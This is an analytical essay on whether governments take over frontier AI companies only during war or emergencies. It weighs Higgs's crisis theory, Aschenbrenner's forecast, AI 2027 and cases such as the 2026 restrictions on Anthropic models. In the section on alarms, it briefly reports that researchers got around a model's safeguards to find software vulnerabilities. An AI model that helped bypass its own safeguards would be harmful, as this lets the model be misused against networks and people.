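# War and national emergency as the trigger for state takeovers of technology

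## What counts as a state takeover, and what the historical argument says

Governments have sometimes taken control of technologies that private firms built or ran. During the First World War, the United States government ran the railroads, the telephone and telegraph lines, and the radio stations. During the Second World War, it seized aircraft plants and coal mines and ran its own project to develop the atomic bomb. It returned most of the seized property within a few years. Writers on artificial intelligence now use this history to predict what governments will do about the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

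The simplest form of the historical argument is that states took control of technologies mostly in wartime and gave part of that control back afterwards. The conclusion is that a government will take over frontier AI only once a war or comparable emergency has begun, and will probably give up some control later. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "takeover" and "emergency" mean, and writers use both words for quite different things. "Takeover" can mean anything from demanding a company's test results to installing government managers, and "emergency" can mean anything from a warning about a dangerous product to an invasion.

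### Frontier AI and why a government might want it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general model handles many kinds of work, from writing software to analysing documents. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that several of these companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The companies are private, and Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, put the industry's private funding above $1 trillion. The state has had a small role in frontier AI, given the technology's importance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with the state's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

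Some of the reasons for wanting control are military. Early in 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it against critical computer networks (Newsday, 2026). A state would want that ability for itself and would want to deny it to others. It also wants suppliers that cannot refuse it. The US Department of War and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as the kind of dispute that makes nationalization plausible. Another reason is the risk of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to protect a trained model from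 a determined foreign state without government help. Barnett and Scher add the risks that AI could be used to make biological weapons and that people could lose control of the systems altogether. It is disputed whether any of these worries requires a government to own or run a company.

### Ownership and control

In *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, Hanna defines nationalization as bringing privately controlled assets under public authority, and counts a case when either ownership or control clearly shifts. This rule is sensible for a history, but it groups together rather different events. The US government ran the railroads from the end of 1917, while the companies still owned the track and trains. The Navy bought radio stations and patents outright during the First World War.

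A state takeover happens when the state gains the power to direct a private firm or industry, whether or not it buys anything. Nationalization is a takeover in which the state also becomes the owner. Federal control was the American arrangement of 1917 to 1920, in which the government ran private property and paid the owners rent. The Post Office's control of the telephone lines was therefore a takeover without nationalization. Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo, two scholars whom Hanna quotes, compare it to a change of management.

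A government can also own part of a company without having much control over it. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest shareholder. A stake of that size does not by itself let officials run the factories, although Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, interprets this and later purchases as bids for control. A firm can also lose control of its business while staying private. After the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918, the company remained technically private, but it was allowed a profit of one dollar and had almost no decisions left to make.

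Even historians' counts differ, probably for this reason. In *The New Wave of Nationalization*, Mulder (2026) writes that the United States nationalized about a third of its financial capital between 1931 and 1935. Hanna finds no widespread nationalization of existing companies during the Depression, and lists the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and railroads, as a new public enterprise. Someone who looks at where the money came from and someone who looks at who was in charge can disagree about whether a takeover occurred in the same decade.

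The literature on AI has the same problem. Cheng and Katzke reserve "total nationalization" for full state ownership and control, and use "soft nationalization" for the many policy tools that increase government control without going that far. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes nationalization in any form, uses "soft" to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. A rule about who may use a model that transfers no shares is therefore soft nationalization by Cheng and Katzke's definition but not by R Street's.

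*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop that used a much stricter test. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model for its own use. A project would not count if the White House received a daily report on a company's training run and could order a halt, but never did, and the company then released the model itself. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not count either.

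The estimated chance of a state takeover depends heavily on what counts as one. The eleven participants gave, on average, a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appeared in the United States by 2035. They gave only a 4 percent chance that the government would nationalize a company partway through the work. The most likely form, at 14 percent, was a consortium of laboratories under government leadership. Participants were very unsure of the 34 percent estimate, and their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

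### The ladder of control

Between leaving a company alone and abolishing its business lie a number of intermediate measures. In rough order of severity they are:

1. Reporting duties. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense, to make developers share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.
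2. Priority orders, which put the state at the front of the queue. The head of the wartime atomic bomb project, Leslie Groves, held an "AAA" priority for critical materials, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).
3. Conditions on use or release. On June 12, 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
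4. Part ownership. The Intel stake is the plainest example, and by November 2026 Klaassen counted government holdings in 40 companies.
5. Operation. President Wilson took control of the railroads by executive order in December 1917.
6. Full ownership. Britain nationalized the Bank of England and a string of utilities and industries after the Second World War.
7. A ban on private activity. No private party may develop nuclear weapons, a point that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses to show how far state control of a technology can go.

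The rungs are ordered by how much formal power the state acquires, which is a poor guide to how much harm a measure does. The June directive is on the third rung, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Intel, one rung higher, kept selling chips. Governments also skip rungs. The US government first tried to coordinate the railroads through a wartime board, and when that failed it took over running them without buying any shares.

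Informal pressure is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages AI developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require it, and expressly disclaims any licensing scheme, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Later that month, Newsday reported, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Although this was a request, it had the same effect on most customers as a third-rung restriction. The Cairo Review article notes that several AI executives now think they are expected to give the government early access, whatever the order says.

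### War, harm and alarm

A trigger is the event after which a takeover becomes politically and legally possible. War is the clearest trigger. Wilson took over radio on the day the Senate ratified the declaration of war on Germany. He used a standby power, which is a power that Congress writes into law in peacetime for use in an emergency. Congress had passed this one in 1912.

Harm is damage that has already happened, such as a bank failure or an epidemic. According to Mulder, for example, more than half of Germany's bank capital passed to the state in the banking collapse of the early 1930s.

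An alarm is a warning or a demonstration of danger that has not yet caused large damage. Physicists recognized that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible before anyone had built one, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how this recognition set off efforts to control or prevent the bomb. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic also followed an alarm. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to discover software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that nobody had shown it a case where such a bypass led to a harmful result.

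Whether the government acted before or after a crisis in this episode depends on what counts as a crisis. The episode fits the historical argument if an alarm counts, but it is a counterexample, at least for the lower rungs, if only war and harm do.

Both definitions have drawbacks. A government that intervenes can nearly always point to some warning, so if every alarm counts as a crisis, the claim that states act only after a crisis becomes almost impossible to refute. Excluding alarms makes the claim testable, but some familiar wartime cases then become harder to classify. Roosevelt declared an "unlimited national emergency" in May 1941 and seized a strike-bound North American Aviation plant in June, six months before the United States entered the war. Europe was at war, but the United States had not yet been attacked, and a president can declare an emergency in response to an alarm alone.

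The trigger for a takeover is also different from what determines its date. War made Wilson's seizures of the railroads and telephone lines possible, but it did not determine when, or whether, each would happen. The United States had been at war for eight months when he took the railroads and for fifteen when he took the telephone lines. In both industries, a threatened strike had added to the pressure.

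### The cases side by side

| Technology or industry | Country | Dates | Trigger | Highest rung reached | What the state gave back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | US | 1917 to about 1920 | War | Full ownership of some stations; wartime ban on amateurs | The industry, but to a new company, RCA |
| Railroads | US | 1917–1920 | War | Operation | Everything |
| Telephone and telegraph | US | 1918–1919 | War | Operation | Everything |
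| Aircraft (North American Aviation) | US | 1941 | Alarm, or a war abroad | Operation | The plant |
| Nuclear fission | US | From 1942 | Alarm, then war | Ban on private activity | Civilian uses, under license; weapons never |
| Central bank, utilities, other industries | Britain | From 1946 | None current; a war had just ended | Full ownership | Most of the industries, decades later; not the Bank of England |
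| Steel mills | US | 1952 | War in Korea | Operation | Everything, after the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure |
| Insurance (AIG) | US | 2008–2012 | Harm | Part ownership | All of the shares, by sale |
| Chips (Intel) | US | Since 2025 | None clear | Part ownership | Nothing by November 2026 |
| Frontier AI (Fable 5, Mythos 5) | US | June 2026 | Alarm | Conditions on use or release | Fable 5 to everyone; Mythos 5 to approved US organizations |

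The takeovers in two rows of the table had no ordinary trigger. Klaassen stresses that the recent American share purchases, unlike earlier bailouts, were not rescues. Mulder attributes the wider run of nationalizations in the 2020s to slow pressures with no single starting date, such as strategic rivalry and the wish to control minerals. Britain's postwar program counts as a wartime case only if a war can act as a trigger after it ends.

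Fission is also unusual because the American state built the bomb project itself, so there was no earlier private owner to return the plants to. In 1946 they passed to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

The last column can mislead as well, because the old owners did not always regain control when state control ended. The Navy refused to give radio back to the previous companies because of their foreign connections. During the Second World War the government took control of 17 American subsidiaries of German and Japanese firms and, by Hanna's figures, held them for a median of seven years. It kept one of them, the chemical maker General Aniline & Film, until 1965.

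## The view that governments take over only once war or emergency has begun

One common view about frontier AI is that governments can take it over only once a war or national emergency has removed the usual obstacles. In peacetime, a government may want control of a private technology for years without being able to get it, because the owners object, courts protect them, voters see no reason for the upheaval and legislators do not want to pay. If this view is right, the timing of a takeover depends more on when an emergency begins than on what officials want.

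The most developed theory behind this view comes from Robert Higgs, an American economic historian who wanted to explain why the US government had grown so much since 1900. He set it out in an article, *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985), and then in a book, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His examples were railroads, labor law and the gold standard, so applying the theory to AI is an extrapolation.

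### How a crisis enlarges the state

Higgs separates two kinds of government growth. A government that pays market wages to a larger army is bigger, but it is doing more of what it already did. A government that drafts soldiers, or tells a steel mill whose orders to fill first, makes decisions that private people used to make. Higgs wants to explain this second kind, which includes takeovers. Economists usually measure the first kind, through public spending, which can miss a takeover because it may cost the budget very little.

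The process starts when people widely agree that there is a national emergency and want the government to act at once. They lose patience with hearings and consultation, and few people outside government know enough to propose an alternative. Officials therefore have more freedom than usual to follow their own preferences, which Higgs does not assume to be selfish.

They could use that freedom to raise taxes and buy what they need. In Higgs's account, they avoid this because people tolerate a policy less as it costs them more, and money is the easiest cost to notice. Every taxpayer sees a bill, and anyone can add up the national total. Officials with an expensive policy therefore have a strong reason to command resources instead. Conscription at low pay shifts part of the cost of an army from taxpayers to conscripts. Priority orders and price controls shift the cost of weapons to whoever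 would otherwise have bought the steel, and nobody adds up those losses.

One of his examples, the Adamson Act, predates American entry into the First World War. Congress passed it in 1916 to head off a national rail strike. The law in effect raised train crews' pay at the railroads' expense, without a matching increase in the rates the railroads could charge. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. Justice Pitney, dissenting, suggested that Congress might have paid the crews out of public money if the emergency required it.

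The usual defense of commanding resources instead of buying them is that markets are too slow and too cautious for a large war. Higgs replies that the labor and steel do get used, so the economy could physically supply them, and the only question is whether the government could have paid people enough to supply them willingly. He concedes that in a big enough war this might cost more than the government could raise in taxes. This concession is large because it means officials may sometimes command resources out of necessity and not to hide the cost. Determining which reason applied would take evidence about what officials were thinking, and in 1985 Higgs mostly presented this as research still to do.

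Courts then tend to defer to the government. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that postponed mortgage foreclosures. Chief Justice Hughes drew on the Adamson Act case for the doctrine that an emergency does not create power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". Such a ruling outlasts the emergency, and later governments can rely on it whenever they can plausibly describe conditions as a crisis.

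When the crisis ends, the state shrinks, but only part of the way. Higgs plots the logarithm of the government's size against time, so a constant slope means constant percentage growth. The line rises gently, jumps, levels off, falls, and then resumes its gentle rise. Let *G* be the government's actual size and *G\** the size it would have reached without the crisis. For a ratchet effect, *G* must fall after the crisis but stay above *G\**, presumably until the next crisis. Higgs calls staying above *G\** critical, because if *G* drifted back to *G\**, the crisis would have caused only a temporary increase. The theory is hard to test statistically because nobody can observe *G\**, and Higgs's ideal measure of size, which would capture authority as well as spending, does not exist. However, Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, discusses evidence for lasting increases in the size of the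 public sector.

### What remains afterwards

The standard explanation for the incomplete fall is that agencies and their clients fight to survive. Higgs accepts this but thinks it leaves out changes in what judges permit and what the public expects. His own explanation is that people learn from living under emergency controls. Officials get better at running the controls, and some people profit from them. Citizens notice that the government can ration rubber and still hold elections, so they take later warnings about state control less seriously. Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024), adds that repealing some measures has a similar effect because it reassures people that emergency powers go away.

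A power granted in wartime can be used again in peacetime, as happened when the United States left the gold standard. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president regulate dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Wilson used it to stop unlicensed gold exports. Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same power to close the banks on March 6, 1933, the first of the steps that took the country off the gold standard for good. Higgs suspects that the wartime experience had also made influential people more willing to accept the change, but he offers this as a hypothesis for historians to check in the archives.

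Some of what remains after an emergency is the influence of people who served in government during it, which would not appear in a table of public spending. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), an article for the History News Network, Higgs points to the generation of Americans who served in government during the Second World War, many of them under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They went back to law offices and universities with new contacts and a taste for power, and then influenced foreign and defense policy for decades.

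### Is a crisis necessary?

Higgs gives good reasons to expect takeovers during a crisis, but weaker reasons to expect them only then. He rejects single-cause explanations, and in his model government also grows in normal times. Some scholars dismissed the crisis theory because crises seemed sufficient but not necessary for government growth. Higgs replies that no rival theory would pass that test either. This is a fair defense of a general theory of government growth, but it doesn't support a prediction that governments will leave AI companies alone until a war starts.

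A crisis may not be sufficient either. During the depression of 1893 to 1896 in the United States, President Cleveland's administration kept the gold standard despite heavy political damage, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax. Higgs attributes this restraint to political and economic leaders' belief in limited government, which they gave up in the years before 1917. On this account, an emergency produces takeovers only where influential people already consider them a legitimate response.

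How much freedom officials gain also depends more on whether most people believe there is an emergency than on whether anything has been destroyed yet. A warning could therefore be enough if it frightened the whole country, but probably not if it worried only officials and security engineers. The warning that led to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models looks closer to the second kind, and the government's response stopped well short of running the company.

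### A supporter of public ownership reads the record

Higgs regards most of this growth of government as a loss of freedom. Hanna wants more public ownership, but he agrees with Higgs on timing. In his introduction to the Democracy Collaborative's *A History of Nationalization in the United States*, he writes that the country has nationalized private enterprise "especially during times of economic and social crisis", often when companies were holding back the national response through obstruction, incompetence or incapacity. He uses this history to argue that the government should take over the large fossil fuel companies and shut them down because of climate change.

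Higgs and Hanna have opposite politics but see the same pattern, which is some evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if either had started from a full list of takeovers, including those in quiet years. Higgs chose the great crises as his subject, and Hanna calls his history illustrative. Hanna also has a very broad idea of a crisis, which in *Nationalization Is as American as Apple Pie* (2019) includes rising health-care costs, inequality and the erosion of workers' rights along with climate change. By that standard the United States is nearly always in crisis, so it means little to say that takeovers happen during one.

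### What a crisis supplies

Taken together, Higgs and Hanna suggest four things that a government usually lacks in normal times and that a crisis can supply.

The first is legal authority, which requires a statute the president can rely on and judges who will accept the way he uses it. An emergency activates standby powers and tends to make courts more permissive, but it does not guarantee that a takeover will stand. President Truman had to give back the steel mills during the Korean War.

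Public consent also matters, since takeovers burden owners, customers and workers. Higgs ties consent to the scale of the danger. A total war that seems to threaten the nation's survival weakens constitutional limits and public opposition the most. A short or distant war might produce little consent.

The third is money. In a crisis, people put up with higher taxes, and officials can command what they cannot afford to buy. In *What AI nationalization could really look like* (Ufberg, 2026), Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, says that buying the leading AI companies outright is implausible, partly because they are so expensive. But price is less of an obstacle to controlling companies than to owning them, as the railroads showed. Hammond's other objection, that the government would probably damage what it wanted to control, applies to both.

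Finally, a crisis can expose private failures. Hanna's three categories of failure, obstruction, incompetence and incapacity, each give officials a simple public reason to step in. In 1941, for example, a strike at North American Aviation stopped work at a plant that built military aircraft. An AI company might provide a similar reason by refusing an order in wartime or letting a foreign state steal its best model.

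The word "only" is justified only if these four things rarely come together without a crisis. This is probably the view's weakest point, because Congress can pass a law in a calm year, and a company can fail while the rest of the country is doing well.

### What the view predicts for AI

If this view holds for frontier AI, governments will for a long time ask for information, restrict some releases and write demanding contracts, but will not run the companies. Ufberg comes close to this view in the business magazine Fast Company, where he calls a literal federal takeover highly unlikely outside an extraordinary crisis.

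A major war, or a disaster that most people blamed on AI, would change the forecast. Officials would probably act under whatever laws they already had. If Higgs is right about hidden costs, they would not start by buying companies at market prices. They would give government work priority in the data centers, set the price of computing, and perhaps require key engineers to stay in their jobs. Once the emergency had passed, the owners would get most of their freedom back. Some of the licensing offices, security rules and court precedents would remain, as would a group of officials who had learned to direct an AI company.

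The forecast's claim about timing would be wrong if a government took over the running of a leading AI company when there was no war or widely recognized emergency. A large AI disaster that did not lead to a takeover would not disprove that claim, but it would make Higgs's mechanism look weaker.

### When the emergency is economic

Higgs counts depressions as well as wars among the great American crises, though he thinks depressions change opinion less. His table of federal controls suggests that depressions also lead to milder measures. The government ran the railroads in the First World War, but in the Depression Congress only extended their regulation. For industry in general, the government made loans and sponsored cartels during the Depression.

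Even so, the most explicit recent proposal to nationalize AI companies after a crisis concerns a market failure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform much alike, which holds prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Investors might conclude that the companies will never earn a growing return, and the companies would then collapse despite their very able researchers and many users.

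Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders want the state to step in at that point and split each company in two. Public managers would run the research and product side much like a national laboratory. The data centers would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff pay would follow civil service scales. Researchers who disliked this could leave, which seems a real weakness in the plan because they are much of what the state would be trying to save.

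Schneier and Sanders are making a recommendation, not a forecast, and they say the timeline is unclear. Their scenario supplies two of the four things well, because the private failure would be obvious and a failed company should be cheaper to buy. The public might not consent, however, because rescuing an AI company can look like rescuing its shareholders. The journalist Spencer Ackerman recounts in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that his column calling for the companies to be expropriated drew an angry response, and he had to explain that he opposed any bailout. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) urged Congress to act before an economic crisis and to prevent a bailout of the industry. A government could also let the companies fail and take over only what they had built. *After the AI Crash* (2026) recommends turning data centers that lose their commercial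 value into a public cloud computing service.

AI's success could also cause an economic emergency if it replaced workers faster than they could find other jobs. Hammond told Ufberg that a few companies might automate huge portions of the economy and send the gains to a very small group of investors. He sees a plausible case for a public fund to hold a share of those gains. Such a fund would be much less than a takeover, and Hammond's case for it does not depend on a crisis.

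Politicians have also begun discussing the idea before any mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump said in June 2026 that he had spoken to the companies about giving the American public a stake in them, partly so that people would "like it better". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first pitched the idea to him in early 2025. If severe job losses followed, demands for government action would be strong, but the companies would probably be worth more than ever, so taxing them or taking a share of their profits would be far easier than buying them.

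## The view that governments will take over before a crisis

Other writers expect governments to act before a crisis, because a technology that changes the balance of power makes waiting too dangerous. A government can still rescue a bank after it fails, but taking over the company that built a country's best AI model may achieve very little after a rival has stolen the model or used a much better one in a war. Officials who understood this would want control while their country was still ahead. But these writers have to explain why officials would understand it in time, and how they would act without the legal authority, public consent and money that a crisis provides.

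### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He presented this as a prediction rather than a wish, although he also argued at length in the chapter that the country needs such a project.

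The forecast has rough dates. In 2025 or 2026, AI would earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperform people with doctorates at solving problems. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn somber, and officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project would begin between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, would follow by 2030.

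Aschenbrenner expected a scare to make officials take AI seriously, even without a war or a catastrophe. The scare might be a "genuinely terrifying" demonstration, such as an AI system helping novices make biological weapons or breaking into critical computer systems by itself. He also thought it fairly likely that discovering Chinese spies inside the American laboratories would be a major factor.

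He thought the need for security alone would justify the project, because a private company probably could not protect a model from the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He also objected to letting a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He thought regulation would be too slow, because someone might have to decide whether to delay training a model by three months when the evidence was ambiguous and the situation was changing every week.

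Aschenbrenner thought the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than nationalization. It might be a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud computing companies. He expected companies to develop civilian uses privately once the danger had passed. The forecast is harder to score because it covers such different arrangements. A joint venture with the government in charge would be a takeover, but ordinary defense contracts, which leave a supplier free to run its business, would not.

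Aschenbrenner's historical parallels are also rather poor examples of governments acting before a crisis. One is March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks of officials brushing off warnings about Covid. People were already dying by then, so Congress was responding to harm. The other is the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but by Aschenbrenner's own account the full-scale American effort started only in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. He concedes that the government will be "incredibly late" with AI too.

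### The forecast in late 2026

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by the commentator Dubach (2026), compares the essay with events up to May 2026 and finds that most of the technical forecasts it examines had come true or were on course. For example, when Aschenbrenner wrote, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 60 percent on a graduate-level science test, and he predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two. By May 2026, one of Google's models scored 94 percent.

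The political forecasts did much worse. The AI laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. An executive order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it mobilized the Energy Department's laboratories, not the AI companies. Aschenbrenner had implied that nobody would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but in November 2025 the US government authorized the export of 70,000 advanced AI chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

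The forecast has not failed yet, because its window runs to 2028. But the mixed record exposes a weak step in the reasoning. Aschenbrenner assumed that capable AI would convince officials of its importance and that they would then act, but officials can be convinced and still not act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission was recommending almost exactly the program Aschenbrenner predicted, but no such program followed. Officials may also recognize AI's importance and conclude that private companies are winning the race and should be left alone.

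Aschenbrenner could reply that he never expected a commission's report to be enough, and that in early 2020 the government also did little until it suddenly did a great deal. That is reasonable, but it means that years of inaction are hardly evidence against his prediction until its deadline passes. A stronger objection is that something like the scare he predicts has already happened. The 2026 warnings about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models were close to one of his examples, and the government restricted who could use the models but did not take over the company. Perhaps the warnings were not frightening enough, in which case a takeover may require an alarm that looks much like a disaster.

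Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he backs Anthropic, a private company, in his November 2026 letter to investors. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese account of the same letter, adds that Anthropic is the fund's largest unlisted investment and that he expects the leading laboratories to have combined annualized revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Backing Anthropic does not necessarily conflict with his prediction of a government project. Dubach sees the fund as a hedge that collects private profits before the state takes over, and Anthropic could stay private under the kind of defense contract that Aschenbrenner described. Still, the revenue forecast suggests that he expects the companies to be selling a great deal to ordinary customers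 well into the period when the project was supposed to start.

### The government's part in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how officials might behave, through a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They wrote it as a forecast, not a recommendation, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

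China moves first in *AI 2027*. In the middle of 2026 its leaders see that the best Chinese companies are about six months behind OpenBrain, and they begin to nationalize AI research. The companies start by sharing information. Over the next year the best researchers join a single group, with a huge data center at a nuclear power plant. China is losing the race but has had no crisis, so this is a takeover before a crisis. But it happens in a one-party state, where owners, courts and voters can do much less to obstruct the leadership than they could in the United States.

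The American government is slower. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly gives OpenBrain a contract with a high-priority rating. In February 2027 the company shows officials a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalization, and a staffer writes a memo on the options. The president's advisers, all technology industry leaders, warn him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the contract. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team only after Chinese agents steal the model.

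The American officials in this story see the danger, discuss a takeover and decide against it. The scene is fiction, but it was written as a best guess at what would happen, and it fits the objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast fairly well.

Members of the same group have since recommended earlier and stronger government action. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

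### Whether strategic technologies always end under the state

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026), Jared James Grogan argues that governments have asserted authority over every dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, that materially changed the power of states. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. If every important military technology eventually comes under state control, one president's hesitation matters less. Grogan says the timing depends on how capable the technology has become, on security incidents and on whether foreign rivals have caught up. He thinks all of these conditions came together for AI in 2025 and 2026, without a war.

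Grogan's claim covers only national security uses of a technology, and he uses "authority" to mean control over those uses, not ownership of the technology. The internet counts as an example because the US government runs classified networks separate from the public one. By that standard, the prediction would come true without a takeover if a government ran its own secure copy of an AI model and let OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling theirs. Grogan recommends something like this. He thinks open-weight models best meet the government's needs, since it can run and modify them without asking the developer.

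Cryptography is a difficult case for Grogan. The US government classified encryption as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but it lost because open-source encryption spread beyond its control. He counts the episode in his favor because the government had first established the principle that it was entitled to access. But it is hard to think of an outcome that wouldn't count as state authority if this defeat does.

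AI may also be more like encryption than nuclear weapons. Dubach points out that nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states can control, while anyone who steals a trained model can copy it endlessly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The R Street Institute observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If so, current calls to control AI are weak evidence that control will follow.

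### What "before" means if an alarm comes first

By "before a crisis", these writers mostly mean before a war or large-scale harm, but after an alarming event. Hardly any of them expect American officials to take over a company on the basis of AI progress trends alone. Aschenbrenner expects a terrifying demonstration or a spying scandal to come first. In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model leads to tighter control, and Grogan includes security incidents among his causes.

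This puts them closer to Higgs than they first appear, because his theory also allows for a takeover after a warning that frightens the whole country. They still disagree about who has to be frightened. If a scare among officials is enough, a takeover could come soon and with little public warning. But this view is hard to distinguish from the view that governments wait for an emergency if most of the country has to be frightened first.

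Whether a government needs a crisis first probably depends on the kind of takeover. Congress is unlikely to appropriate trillions of dollars because of a classified briefing, so Aschenbrenner's project seems to need public alarm. A president who relied on existing law might need less of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow the president to make companies accept government contracts, and to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

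The theft of a model is hard to classify in these terms. It is a kind of harm, because the country has lost something valuable, but the public may see no damage. It might therefore alarm officials much more than voters, and the government might send soldiers to guard a data center before changing who runs the company.

The government has also threatened compulsion when there was little alarm. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Officials did not carry out the threat, but it shows that an early takeover could have motives other than fear of the technology.

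### Calls for a takeover now

Some people think the warnings so far justify a takeover. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, called for nationalization in Politico Magazine in August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman described AI in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* as a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave in the hands of oligarchs. In a follow-up in November, Ackerman proposed using the Defense Production Act for the takeover and said that the owners should get nothing.

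Much of his evidence is warnings from insiders. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

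Ackerman is unsure whether to believe the warnings. He notes that many people suspect the companies of exaggerating AI's power before they sell shares to the public, and says that outsiders cannot tell whether they are. His case does not rest only on the warnings, because he also objects to the loss of white-collar jobs and to a few men holding so much power. He would presumably want to seize the companies even if the talk of extinction turned out to be marketing.

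Paying the owners nothing would be a serious legal problem, since the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) raised this objection to Senator Sanders's less drastic plan to take half of the companies' stock. Ackerman's proposal also seems to have little organized support. He says he wants the American left to get comfortable with taking industries from their owners, and admits that none of the books that inspired him proposed nationalization.

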